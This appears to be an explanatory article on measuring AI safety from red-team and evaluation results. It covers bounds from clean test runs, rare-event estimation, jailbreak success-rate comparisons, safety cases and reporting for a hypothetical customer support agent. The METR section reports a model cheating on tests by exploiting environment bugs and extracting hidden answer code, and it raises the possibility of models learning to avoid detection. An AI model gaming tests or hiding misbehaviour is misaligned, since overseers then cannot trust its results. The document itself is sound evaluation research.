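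OpenAI's comparison of public chat data with its own traffic comes close to checking such an assumption. It found that 95% of the predictions from public chats were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate, across kinds of failure whose rates spanned four orders of magnitude. An evaluator who applied that factor would raise a 1% bound to 11%. But the factor comes from one company's chatbots and mostly ordinary conversations, so it is weak evidence about fraudsters who want account records. It also relates overall rates, so it doesn't limit how common any particular request may be.

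The bounds above treat all leaks as one kind of event. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper bound on the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound changes as results come in, and testers can stop once it drops below a threshold they chose. Without further assumptions, testers can't fix a useful bound of this type before the test, because failures could be spread over so many rare kinds that testers would keep finding new ones. The method also works when the test distribution differs from deployment, provided testers know the difference, which the support agent's evaluator does not.

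### The claim that each reading permits

The same 300 clean attempts support different statements on the three readings of a threat model.

| Reading | Claim | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stipulated | Under the conditions on the sheet, fewer than 1% of attempts like the testers' succeed, with 95% confidence | Independent attempts from a stated test distribution, and reliable scoring |
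| Subjective | The success rate is below 1% with probability 63%, and the company should expect about 0.5 leaks in 100,000 requests | The evaluator's priors for the fix and for the hostile share, and her belief that real attackers do about as well as testers |
| Descriptive | Fewer than 1.8% of real attempts will succeed, with 95% confidence | No kind of attempt is more than 1.8 times as common in deployment, and the agent behaves the same there |

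The stipulated claim needs the fewest assumptions and is the least useful to a manager deciding on a release. The subjective claim gives her a number she can use in the company's rule. The 0.5 is the evaluator's new average success rate, 0.44%, multiplied by the 109 attempts she expects.

On the descriptive reading, even a correct *k* isn't enough to predict the number of leaks, which also depends on the true hostile share. A 1.8% success rate means about 0.2 leaks in the low-attack scenario and 18 in the high-attack one. If the evaluator doesn't know which scenario applies, she should report the expected number of leaks for each. She shouldn't write something like "the agent leaks in fewer than 1% of cases", because that is a claim about customers based on evidence for a claim about testers.

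### How far a clean result should move an opinion

Kaur asks how strongly a clean result favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose a system's harm rate is either *p*, which would be unacceptable, or a fraction *r* of that, which would be acceptable. The chance of a clean run of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *rp*)ⁿ in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*

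Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ.

An evaluator multiplies her odds that the system is unacceptable by Λ, so a value near 1 barely changes them. For the tightened identity check, *p* was 1% and *r* was 0.1, so 300 clean attempts give a Λ of 0.066. Her odds fall from 9:1 to about 0.6:1, which is the 37% probability given earlier.

Kaur's main examples use an *r* of 0.5, because developers often claim to have halved a risk. Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

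*n* ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)] ≈ −ln τ / [*p*(1 − *r*)].

| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Less than a 5% chance that a system with this rate passes | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
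| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The paper is a single-author preprint, but the mathematics is simple enough that anyone can check the table with a calculator. Kaur does not claim the mathematics is new and traces the bound for zero failures to a 1983 medical article.

The two theorems in the paper state what the table implies for an evaluator who can afford only *N* trials. There is a boundary at a harm rate of roughly

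−ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)].

A feasible number of clean trials can change the odds by the required factor if the harm's rate is above a certain boundary, but not if it is below, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 trials and a requirement to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. Public lists of harmful prompts have far fewer than 100,000 items. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100, so it can support strong claims about harms that occur 1% of the time and hardly any about harms that occur once in 10,000.

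The support agent's evaluator avoids the boundary by testing only deliberate attempts. If about 1% of attempts succeed, a few hundred are informative, whereas 100,000 ordinary requests without a leak would barely change anyone's estimate of a one-in-a-million leak rate.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one failure, and concludes that the clean run is stronger evidence above a certain harm rate, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. It is mostly misleading to suggest that a clean run could therefore outweigh a discovered failure, because a single failure can also favour the lower rate. For example, 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a 1% rate and about 2.6 at a 0.5% rate, so a single failure favours 0.5%. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean run stronger, only for harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether a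 system can produce some harmful output at all, one reproducible example is enough to show that it can, and no number of clean trials can rule it out.

### Skilled testers and the threshold for evidence

When harm is rare, a fixed list of prompts is a weak way to tell a bad system from a good one, and a skilled team may do much better. Suppose the team breaks into an unacceptable agent in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. If the team fails to break in during one campaign, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, which divides the odds that the agent is unacceptable by nine. With a fixed list and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts.

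If the team would also break into an acceptable agent 85% of the time, a failed campaign cuts the odds only by a factor of 1.5. A high success rate on bad systems therefore isn't enough to make a team's failure informative; its success rate on good systems has to be different. To measure the rate on bad systems, Kaur recommends a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The company could have the team attack the old version of the support agent. The rate on good systems is harder to measure because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable.

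How small should the likelihood ratio be? Kaur derives the answer from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unacceptable system divided by the cost of delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice if the odds that the system is unacceptable are no more than 1/*L*. Since the new odds are the old odds, *O*, multiplied by Λ, the test has to reach

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*).

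If the odds are even and a mistaken release is 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01. This requires 915 clean trials at a harm rate of 1 in 100, and 92,097 at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

For the tightened identity check, suppose a mistaken release would be five times as bad as a needless delay. The sceptical evaluator, with odds of 9 to 1 against the fix, needs a τ of 1/45, which takes 421 clean attempts. Her colleague, with even odds, needs 178. After 300 clean attempts, he would release the agent and she would keep testing, although they agree about the results and how bad each mistake would be. They can't settle their disagreement with the formula, but they can use it to work out that she would need 121 more clean attempts before releasing the agent.

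### Estimating failures too rare to count

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that failures nobody saw in testing become likely once millions of people use a model, and says research on the problem is still in its infancy. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. One approach is therefore to learn more from each test request than whether a single answer was harmful.

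Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. If the requests in deployment have the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Most of this risk tends to come from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, which a small test may miss. The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of requests increases, so they fit a line to the test's ten highest values and extend it.

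Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing, and the worst has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves between the top 1%, which is roughly the worst of 100 requests, and the worst of 1,000. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. A test that sampled one answer per request would almost certainly have shown no failures, yet someone in a deployment of 100,000 requests would find a request that fails one time in ten.

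In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, the forecast for the single worst request was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. That forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

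A factor of ten is good accuracy for behavior that never appeared in the test, but it's too coarse for the support agent, where the two attack scenarios put the company on opposite sides of its limit. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, because measuring all the harmful answers would have taken too much compute. The researchers assumed that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and they didn't study attackers who adapt.

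*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows how to relax the assumption that the test and deployment distributions are the same in a related forecasting method. If outcomes beyond a certain severity are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the evaluator can make the forecast for a deployment ρ times as large. With a ρ of 3, she would treat 100,000 requests as 300,000. The worst outcome that occurs could still be more severe than forecast.

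Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, address the effort needed to measure harmful answers properly. They first show why repeated sampling matters. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models they tested, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

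Their solution is *importance sampling*. They build a version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from that version, and correct for the change. If *p*(*y*) is the chance that the original model gives the answer *y*, and *q*(*y*) is the chance that the altered one does, each harmful answer counts as *p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*). Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. In 500 samples the altered model produces it about 100 times, each counting as 1/2,000, so the estimate is

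100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.01%.

On their test requests, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, even though the original model would probably not have produced an output that rare in 500 tries.

The same experiments show that a result for one wording of a request may not hold for another. Another language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, although the first figure is too small to verify by ordinary sampling.

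Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case for unseen requests from a sample of 30% of the rewordings. This was a fairly easy form of the task, because the random split left versions of nearly every original request on both sides. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters. A company that builds its support agent on another developer's model usually won't have that access and would have to ask the developer to run the analysis.

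In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model instead of adjusting it, and estimate much rarer events, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of their estimates on the language model GPT-2 were on average within a factor of about 16 of the true value. They also explain that if a failure can happen in two ways and the altered model produces only one of them, such methods will usually leave out the other, so the estimate will be too low and may look stable. Many of their test events were harmless, such as the appearance of particular words, because researchers can calculate the true probability of those. The larger of their two models has about 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

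In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one, and give more of the sampling budget to partly written answers that seem to be heading for the failure.

Which estimator is best can depend on how serious underestimates are compared with overestimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on very small models. A method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised heavily, and a less biased one usually did better when the penalties were about equal. The comparison also required designing a score that stays finite when a method returns an estimate of zero. Such estimates are common for the rarest events, and taking them literally is dangerous.

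Most of these newer methods, including importance sampling as Angell and Yang use it, measure how often a *given* request fails. The support agent's evaluator could use them to learn that some of her 300 clean attempts came close to succeeding, but not to learn which requests customers will send.

### When two success rates can be compared

A company often wants to know whether one system is safer than another. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, comparing the systems' attack success rates can support such a conclusion only if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which they call *conceptual coherence*, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity.

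Their main example breaks the first condition. A published study reported that one jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of goals and another on 31%, on the same model. The first method had 392 tries at each goal, and the researchers judged the most promising answer, while the second method had one try. The figures therefore estimate different things, like a two-year survival rate for one drug and a three-year rate for another.

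The evaluator can't fix this by converting the average success rate for one try into a rate for 392 tries, because she would need each goal's success rate separately. If every goal has a 1% chance per try, the rate for 392 tries is the 98% calculated earlier. But if 1% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, the average is 1% for both one try and 392.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked how much of a jailbreak's measured success repeated tries could explain. They ran 160 unmodified requests 50 times each on a small Llama 2 model, and 83% of the requests produced at least one answer that the judge marked as a success. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88%, give or take four points. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the advantage of a sophisticated method looks much smaller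 when unmodified requests get as many tries.

Even with equal numbers of tries, scoring errors can create a difference. In another of their examples, two systems both misbehave on half of the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet the measured success rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems:

| | First system | Second system |
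|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 90% | 76% |
| Harmless answers that it wrongly flags | 30% | 16% |
| Measured success rate | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% |

An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate the true rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the measured rate and dividing by the difference between the two error rates in the column, which gives 0.5 for each system. Knowing only that the judge is 80% accurate isn't enough. Judges' error rates do differ between systems in practice, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting them separately for each system. They cite researchers whose judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake the judges seldom made with other models.

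Test results also vary by chance, and comparing two systems takes more data than setting an upper bound on one system's harm rate. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts per system, the chance is about 23%. So 520 prompts can be enough to show that a system's harm rate is below 1%, but they are far too few to show that it is safer than its predecessor.

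Small samples can exaggerate the benefit of a safeguard too. In a hypothetical case from *R-BED*, 12 of 40 attacks succeed without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it, which looks like a 24-fold reduction. The framework recommends dividing the upper bound on the success rate with the safeguard by the lower bound without it. That gives 0.41, so the cautious claim is that the safeguard cuts the success rate by a little more than half.

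Evaluators need similar caution when they combine the results for two safeguards. Suppose the identity check lets 1% of attempts through and a filter on outgoing replies misses 5% of leaks. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.05% of attempts get past both, but an attempt that gets past the check may also be more likely to get past the filter. Without evidence that the two fail independently, *R-BED* allows only the conclusion that the rate at which both fail is no higher than the failure rate of the better safeguard, here 1%.

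Readers usually can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards. In the studies that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, definitions of success were often ambiguous, and the published code often left out the calculation. The saved data were not detailed enough either, so the reviewers had to run new experiments. If an evaluator saves every try, with its reply and the judge's verdict, others can recalculate the success rate for one try or fifty.

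## How to report the result

Readers of an evaluation may disagree with the evaluator about who will use the system. If she reports results for each kind of use before giving an overall harm rate, readers can apply their own guess about the mix of users. They can't do this with the overall rate alone, because it already depends on her guess.

### Results for each kind of use

Suppose the company is also considering two support agents from outside suppliers. System A leaks data on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and 2% of attacks. System B leaks data on 1 in 20,000 ordinary requests and 0.5% of attacks. The company should expect these numbers of leaks in 100,000 requests:

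| Share of requests that are attacks | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (low-attack scenario) | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.109% (the evaluator's average) | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1% (high-attack scenario) | 21 | 10 |

If *h* is the share of attacks, the two systems have the same harm rate when

*h* × 2% + (1 − *h*) × 0.001% = *h* × 0.5% + (1 − *h*) × 0.005%,

which gives an *h* of about 0.27%. A is safer below that share and B is safer above it. The evaluator's average is 0.109%, so she would call A the safer system. A colleague who gives the high-attack scenario a probability above 26% should prefer B. He can work this out from the four failure rates, but not from a report that says only that A is safer.

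Reporting the unadjusted overall failure rate from the test is even worse. If half of the test requests are attacks, A fails on about 1% of all requests and B on about 0.25%, so B looks four times as safe. That ranking would suit a product with as many attackers as honest customers, which nobody expects.

Each rate also needs its own confidence interval. Suppose the evaluator sends each system 100,000 ordinary requests and sees one leak from A and five from B. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.03 to 5.6 leaks for A and 1.6 to 11.7 for B. She can't rule out that A leaks at least as often as B on ordinary requests, in which case B would be safer whenever there are any attacks.

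Separating two kinds of use makes sense if readers may disagree about how common they are, or if the system handles them differently. But every split leaves fewer trials in each group. If the evaluator divides 300 clean attempts equally among ten kinds of attack, the upper bound for each kind is 9.5%, compared with 0.99% for all 300 together. She should choose the groups before the test so that she can't pick the split that looks best.

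### Whose beliefs are in the report

A good report includes the threat model, with each line still marked as a fact, a belief or a choice. For every belief, it should include who holds it and why. After the 300 clean attempts, the evaluator still gave a 37% probability that the tightened identity check had made no difference, while her more optimistic colleague gave about 6%. The report should attribute each estimate to the person who made it, because "We estimate a 37% chance that the fix made no difference" would present one person's pessimistic belief as a finding.

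If a panel of experts supplied the probabilities, the evaluator should report each expert's estimate and how the estimates were combined, since switching from the mean to the median can reverse the decision.

Publishing all this can help attackers, because a fraudster can use a list of untested attacks to decide where to start. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, except for anything that would alert malicious actors to new ways of causing harm. The support agent's evaluator could give the company the full list and publish a shorter one, with a note that it omits some untested attacks.

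Barnett and Thiergart also think developers should run evaluations even when they can't justify the assumptions behind them, but in that case should draw no conclusions beyond the specific tests. In practice, this means using the stipulated reading.

### Counts and Kaur's template

"No harmful outputs" could describe 30 trials or 30,000. Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for reporting clean results, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. The fields fall roughly into these groups:

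| Subject | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| The test | The harm, its threat model, and whether testers used a fixed list or adapted their attacks |
| The counts | The trial unit, the exact numbers of trials and failures, and the number of answers per prompt |
| Related prompts | How strongly their results correlate, and an upper bound that allows for this |
| Strength of evidence | How often the procedure finds failures in unacceptable and acceptable systems, and the likelihood ratio that follows |
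| The standard | The threshold for the evidence, with the costs and prior odds behind it |
| Reach | How far the prompts are from each part of real use, and results for reworded prompts and new attacks |
| The conclusion | The strongest claim that the design supports |

The last entry would most change what developers write. If the unacceptable harm rate is 1 in 100, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts is strong enough to cut the odds that the model's rate is that high to a tenth of what they were. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 10,000, the same run supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 in 174, and Kaur wants the developer to say so. When a harm is too rare for any practical test to detect, the developer should state that clean results can't show that it is absent, and name the other evidence it relies on.

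Kaur says that filling in the template mostly means reporting what developers already have. The support agent's evaluator could fill in the counts and the trial unit within minutes. But developers are less likely to have the procedure's success rates on unacceptable and acceptable systems, and by Kaur's own account they almost never report the rate on unacceptable ones. Results for reworded prompts may also require further tests.

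The template also has gaps. It includes the distance between the test and each part of deployment but not how common each part is, so nobody could calculate a harm rate from it. It requires the prior odds but not the name of the person who holds them. The support agent's evaluator would have to add both the frequencies and the name.

Kaur also reviewed nine public documents from developers of advanced models. Across all nine, only one measured outcome was reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials, presumably the Claude 2 model card's count of harmful cases. None of the documents gave enough information about how results depended on each other to interpret such a failure rate. Kaur calls the review preliminary and leaves the details to separate work, so it is only weak evidence about disclosure in general. Still, developers can publish both counts without running a new experiment.

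### Two kinds of uncertainty

The evaluator should report sampling error separately from uncertainty about deployment, because different evidence reduces each. For the support agent with the tightened check, one table can show both, with one in the rows and the other in the columns. Each cell gives the expected number of leaks in 100,000 requests.

| | Low-attack scenario (90%) | High-attack scenario (10%) |
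|---|---|---|
| The fix worked and 0.1% of attempts succeed (63%) | 0.01 | 1 |
| The fix made no difference and 1% succeed (37%) | 0.1 | 10 |

Only the bottom right cell exceeds the company's limit of two leaks. If the fix and the number of attackers are unrelated, that cell's probability is 0.37 × 0.1, or about 4%. More attempts by the testers would shift probability between the rows, and records of real use would shift it between the columns. A manager who wants to reduce the 4% can see that either would help.

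If the evaluator merged everything into one range of 0.01 to 10 leaks, the manager couldn't tell whether to pay for more testing or for a pilot.

The report should also state how much each belief would have to change to reverse the decision. The evaluator's average success rate after the test is 0.44%. At that rate, the company's rule allows the release unless the probability of the high-attack scenario is above about 45%. At the upper bound of 0.99%, that threshold drops to about 19%. For a reader who thinks 30% is realistic, the decision depends on how much to trust the fix.

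### Three values for one model

Sometimes the result depends on a scoring choice that other evaluators could reasonably make differently. METR (2026) faced this in June when it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

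| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by leaving those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The choice changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a result of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A result of over 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

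The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers the sampling error under METR's usual method, and both of the other estimates lie outside it. Someone who saw only the first row would think METR knew far more than it did. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, so it isn't a neutral compromise. The interval for that estimate reaches 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

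The most useful row depends on the question. A manager who wants working software should count cheating as failure, since a program that fools its tests may not work. Counting it as success measures how well the model gets a passing score by any means, but a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it could do the task.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concludes that the model's software and research skills aren't far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. Because METR states its evidence, readers can accept this conclusion without trusting the time horizons, or doubt it because OpenAI supplied some of that evidence.

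METR also explains what would change its view of a different risk, that a model is seriously misaligned. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A reader who knew only the number of incidents would probably think the risk had fallen.

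Any evaluator whose client can veto the text should also tell readers so, as METR does in its report. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

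### Probability and confidence in a safety case

A developer may use an evaluation as evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. The threat model already contains much of the information a safety case needs about the operating environment.

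A safety case can involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains them with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts a sunny day. She has been wrong on 1 in 20 such predictions, so she has 95% confidence in this one. If she instead predicted a 90% chance of sun, the 90% would describe the weather and the 95% would describe the reliability of her forecasting method.

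*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for a coding agent at a company it calls RobotCorp. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. The case separately lists the supporting claims, the evidence, the conditions each step depends on, and the *defeaters* (reasons that could undo a claim). The case is unfinished, and its conclusion is only that RobotCorp could justify deployment once it has added certain controls and the evidence meets its objectives.

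Suppose a reader has 95% confidence in a finished version of that argument. If the argument is wrong, the chance of harm could be anything up to 100%. So the most she can conclude is that the chance of harm is below

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 5%.

Even if the chance of harm were only 1% when the argument is wrong, the total risk would be about 6 in 10,000, six times the claimed figure. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, which a report that gives only the "1 in 10,000" leaves out.

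Barrett and colleagues contrast a strong claim, such as "The system poses no cyber risk", with a weaker one, that the probability of a certain amount of damage is below some limit. A developer may be able to report the weaker claim with more confidence.

High confidence is hard to reach in either case. Barrett and colleagues studied a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To have 95% confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ is about 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70%. They doubt that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in judgements about the future, and an estimate of how many customers will turn out to be hostile is such a judgement. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that one failure defeats the claim. An argument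 with several separate lines of support might reach higher confidence.

The support agent's evaluator would be wise not to calculate an exact confidence figure by multiplying estimates for each component. Barrett and colleagues find such figures hard to produce and think much of the benefit comes from looking for doubts. She can instead name the component she trusts least, which is probably the assumption that real attackers will do no better than her testers.

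### What the EU's Code requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

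The chapter covers only the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter could therefore apply to the developer of the model behind the support agent, but not to the company that builds the agent.

Before selling a model, a signatory normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report on it. Several of the required items belong to a threat model, although the Code uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity:

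- scenarios for each serious risk that the developer has identified
- how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it
- uncertainties and assumptions about that use, and about the products that will include the model
- an estimate of the probability and severity of harm
- the results of relevant evaluations, with the method, the scoring and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
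- foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold

These rules would give the AI Office much of what a good report needs. In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that they went far beyond industry practice. But the rules leave developers a lot of freedom. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate", and a developer may give a probability as a word such as "unlikely". The chapter doesn't specifically require separate results for each kind of use, or the name of the person whose beliefs a probability expresses.

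Samwald and colleagues are more exact about attackers who try to steal the model. The chapter defines one such group as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, have their own attack infrastructure, and start with no access to the target. Like a design basis threat, this definition specifies whom developers should prepare for, but not how often such a group will attack. For misuse, developers write the scenarios themselves, and their testers must be at least as good at getting the model to perform as the attackers in those scenarios.

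The public sees much less than the AI Office, because developers have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove sensitive material. Outsiders therefore often depend on what a company chooses to say. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, for example, it described the safeguards as "resilient against determined and adaptive misuse". The phrase indicates that the imagined attackers adjust their methods, but readers also need to know what access the attackers had and how many tries they got.

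### A paragraph for the support agent

The support agent's evaluator could summarise her result for the company like this:

> The company will release the support agent if it expects fewer than two leaks in the first 100,000 requests. The testers used the version planned for release, with the new identity check on. Using a customer account and the victim's name and email address, they made 300 attempts to get another customer's details, each written separately and sent in a new conversation. A program and a person checked every reply and found no leak. If real attempts resemble these, the 95% upper bound on their success rate is 0.99%. The test did not measure how many customers will try. The lead evaluator gives a 90% probability that 0.01% of requests will be attempts and a 10% probability that 1% will be. She doubted before the test that the new check would help, and now estimates an average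 success rate of 0.44%. Her estimates imply about 0.5 expected leaks (0.04 at the lower attempt rate and 4.4 at the higher) and about an 11% chance of at least one. She recommends release, but would change her recommendation if the higher attempt rate had a probability above 45%. The testers did not try ordinary requests, long conversations or uploaded documents. One leak in about 65,000 ordinary requests would be enough to exceed the company's limit. The evaluator will review these figures if the first 1,000 requests include three confirmed attempts.

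She got the 11% by calculating a figure for each case and then averaging them, for the same reason that 66% became 19% in the earlier example. She may most want to leave out the sentence about ordinary requests, because it reveals a gap that she can't close without much more testing. Ruling out a leak rate of 1 in 65,000 with 95% confidence would take about 200,000 ordinary requests with no leaks.

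A misleading version is shorter and reads better:

> The support agent passed rigorous adversarial testing. It leaked no customer data in 300 attacks, so the company can be 95% confident that customers' data is safe in over 99% of cases.

The count is correct, and the 99% comes from the upper bound. But "cases" covers every request, including ordinary ones that nobody tested. The paragraph also omits the expected number of attackers, so a reader who disagrees with the evaluator about that number can't adjust the result. Data that is safe in 99% of cases could still leak 1,000 times in 100,000 requests, well over the company's limit of two.
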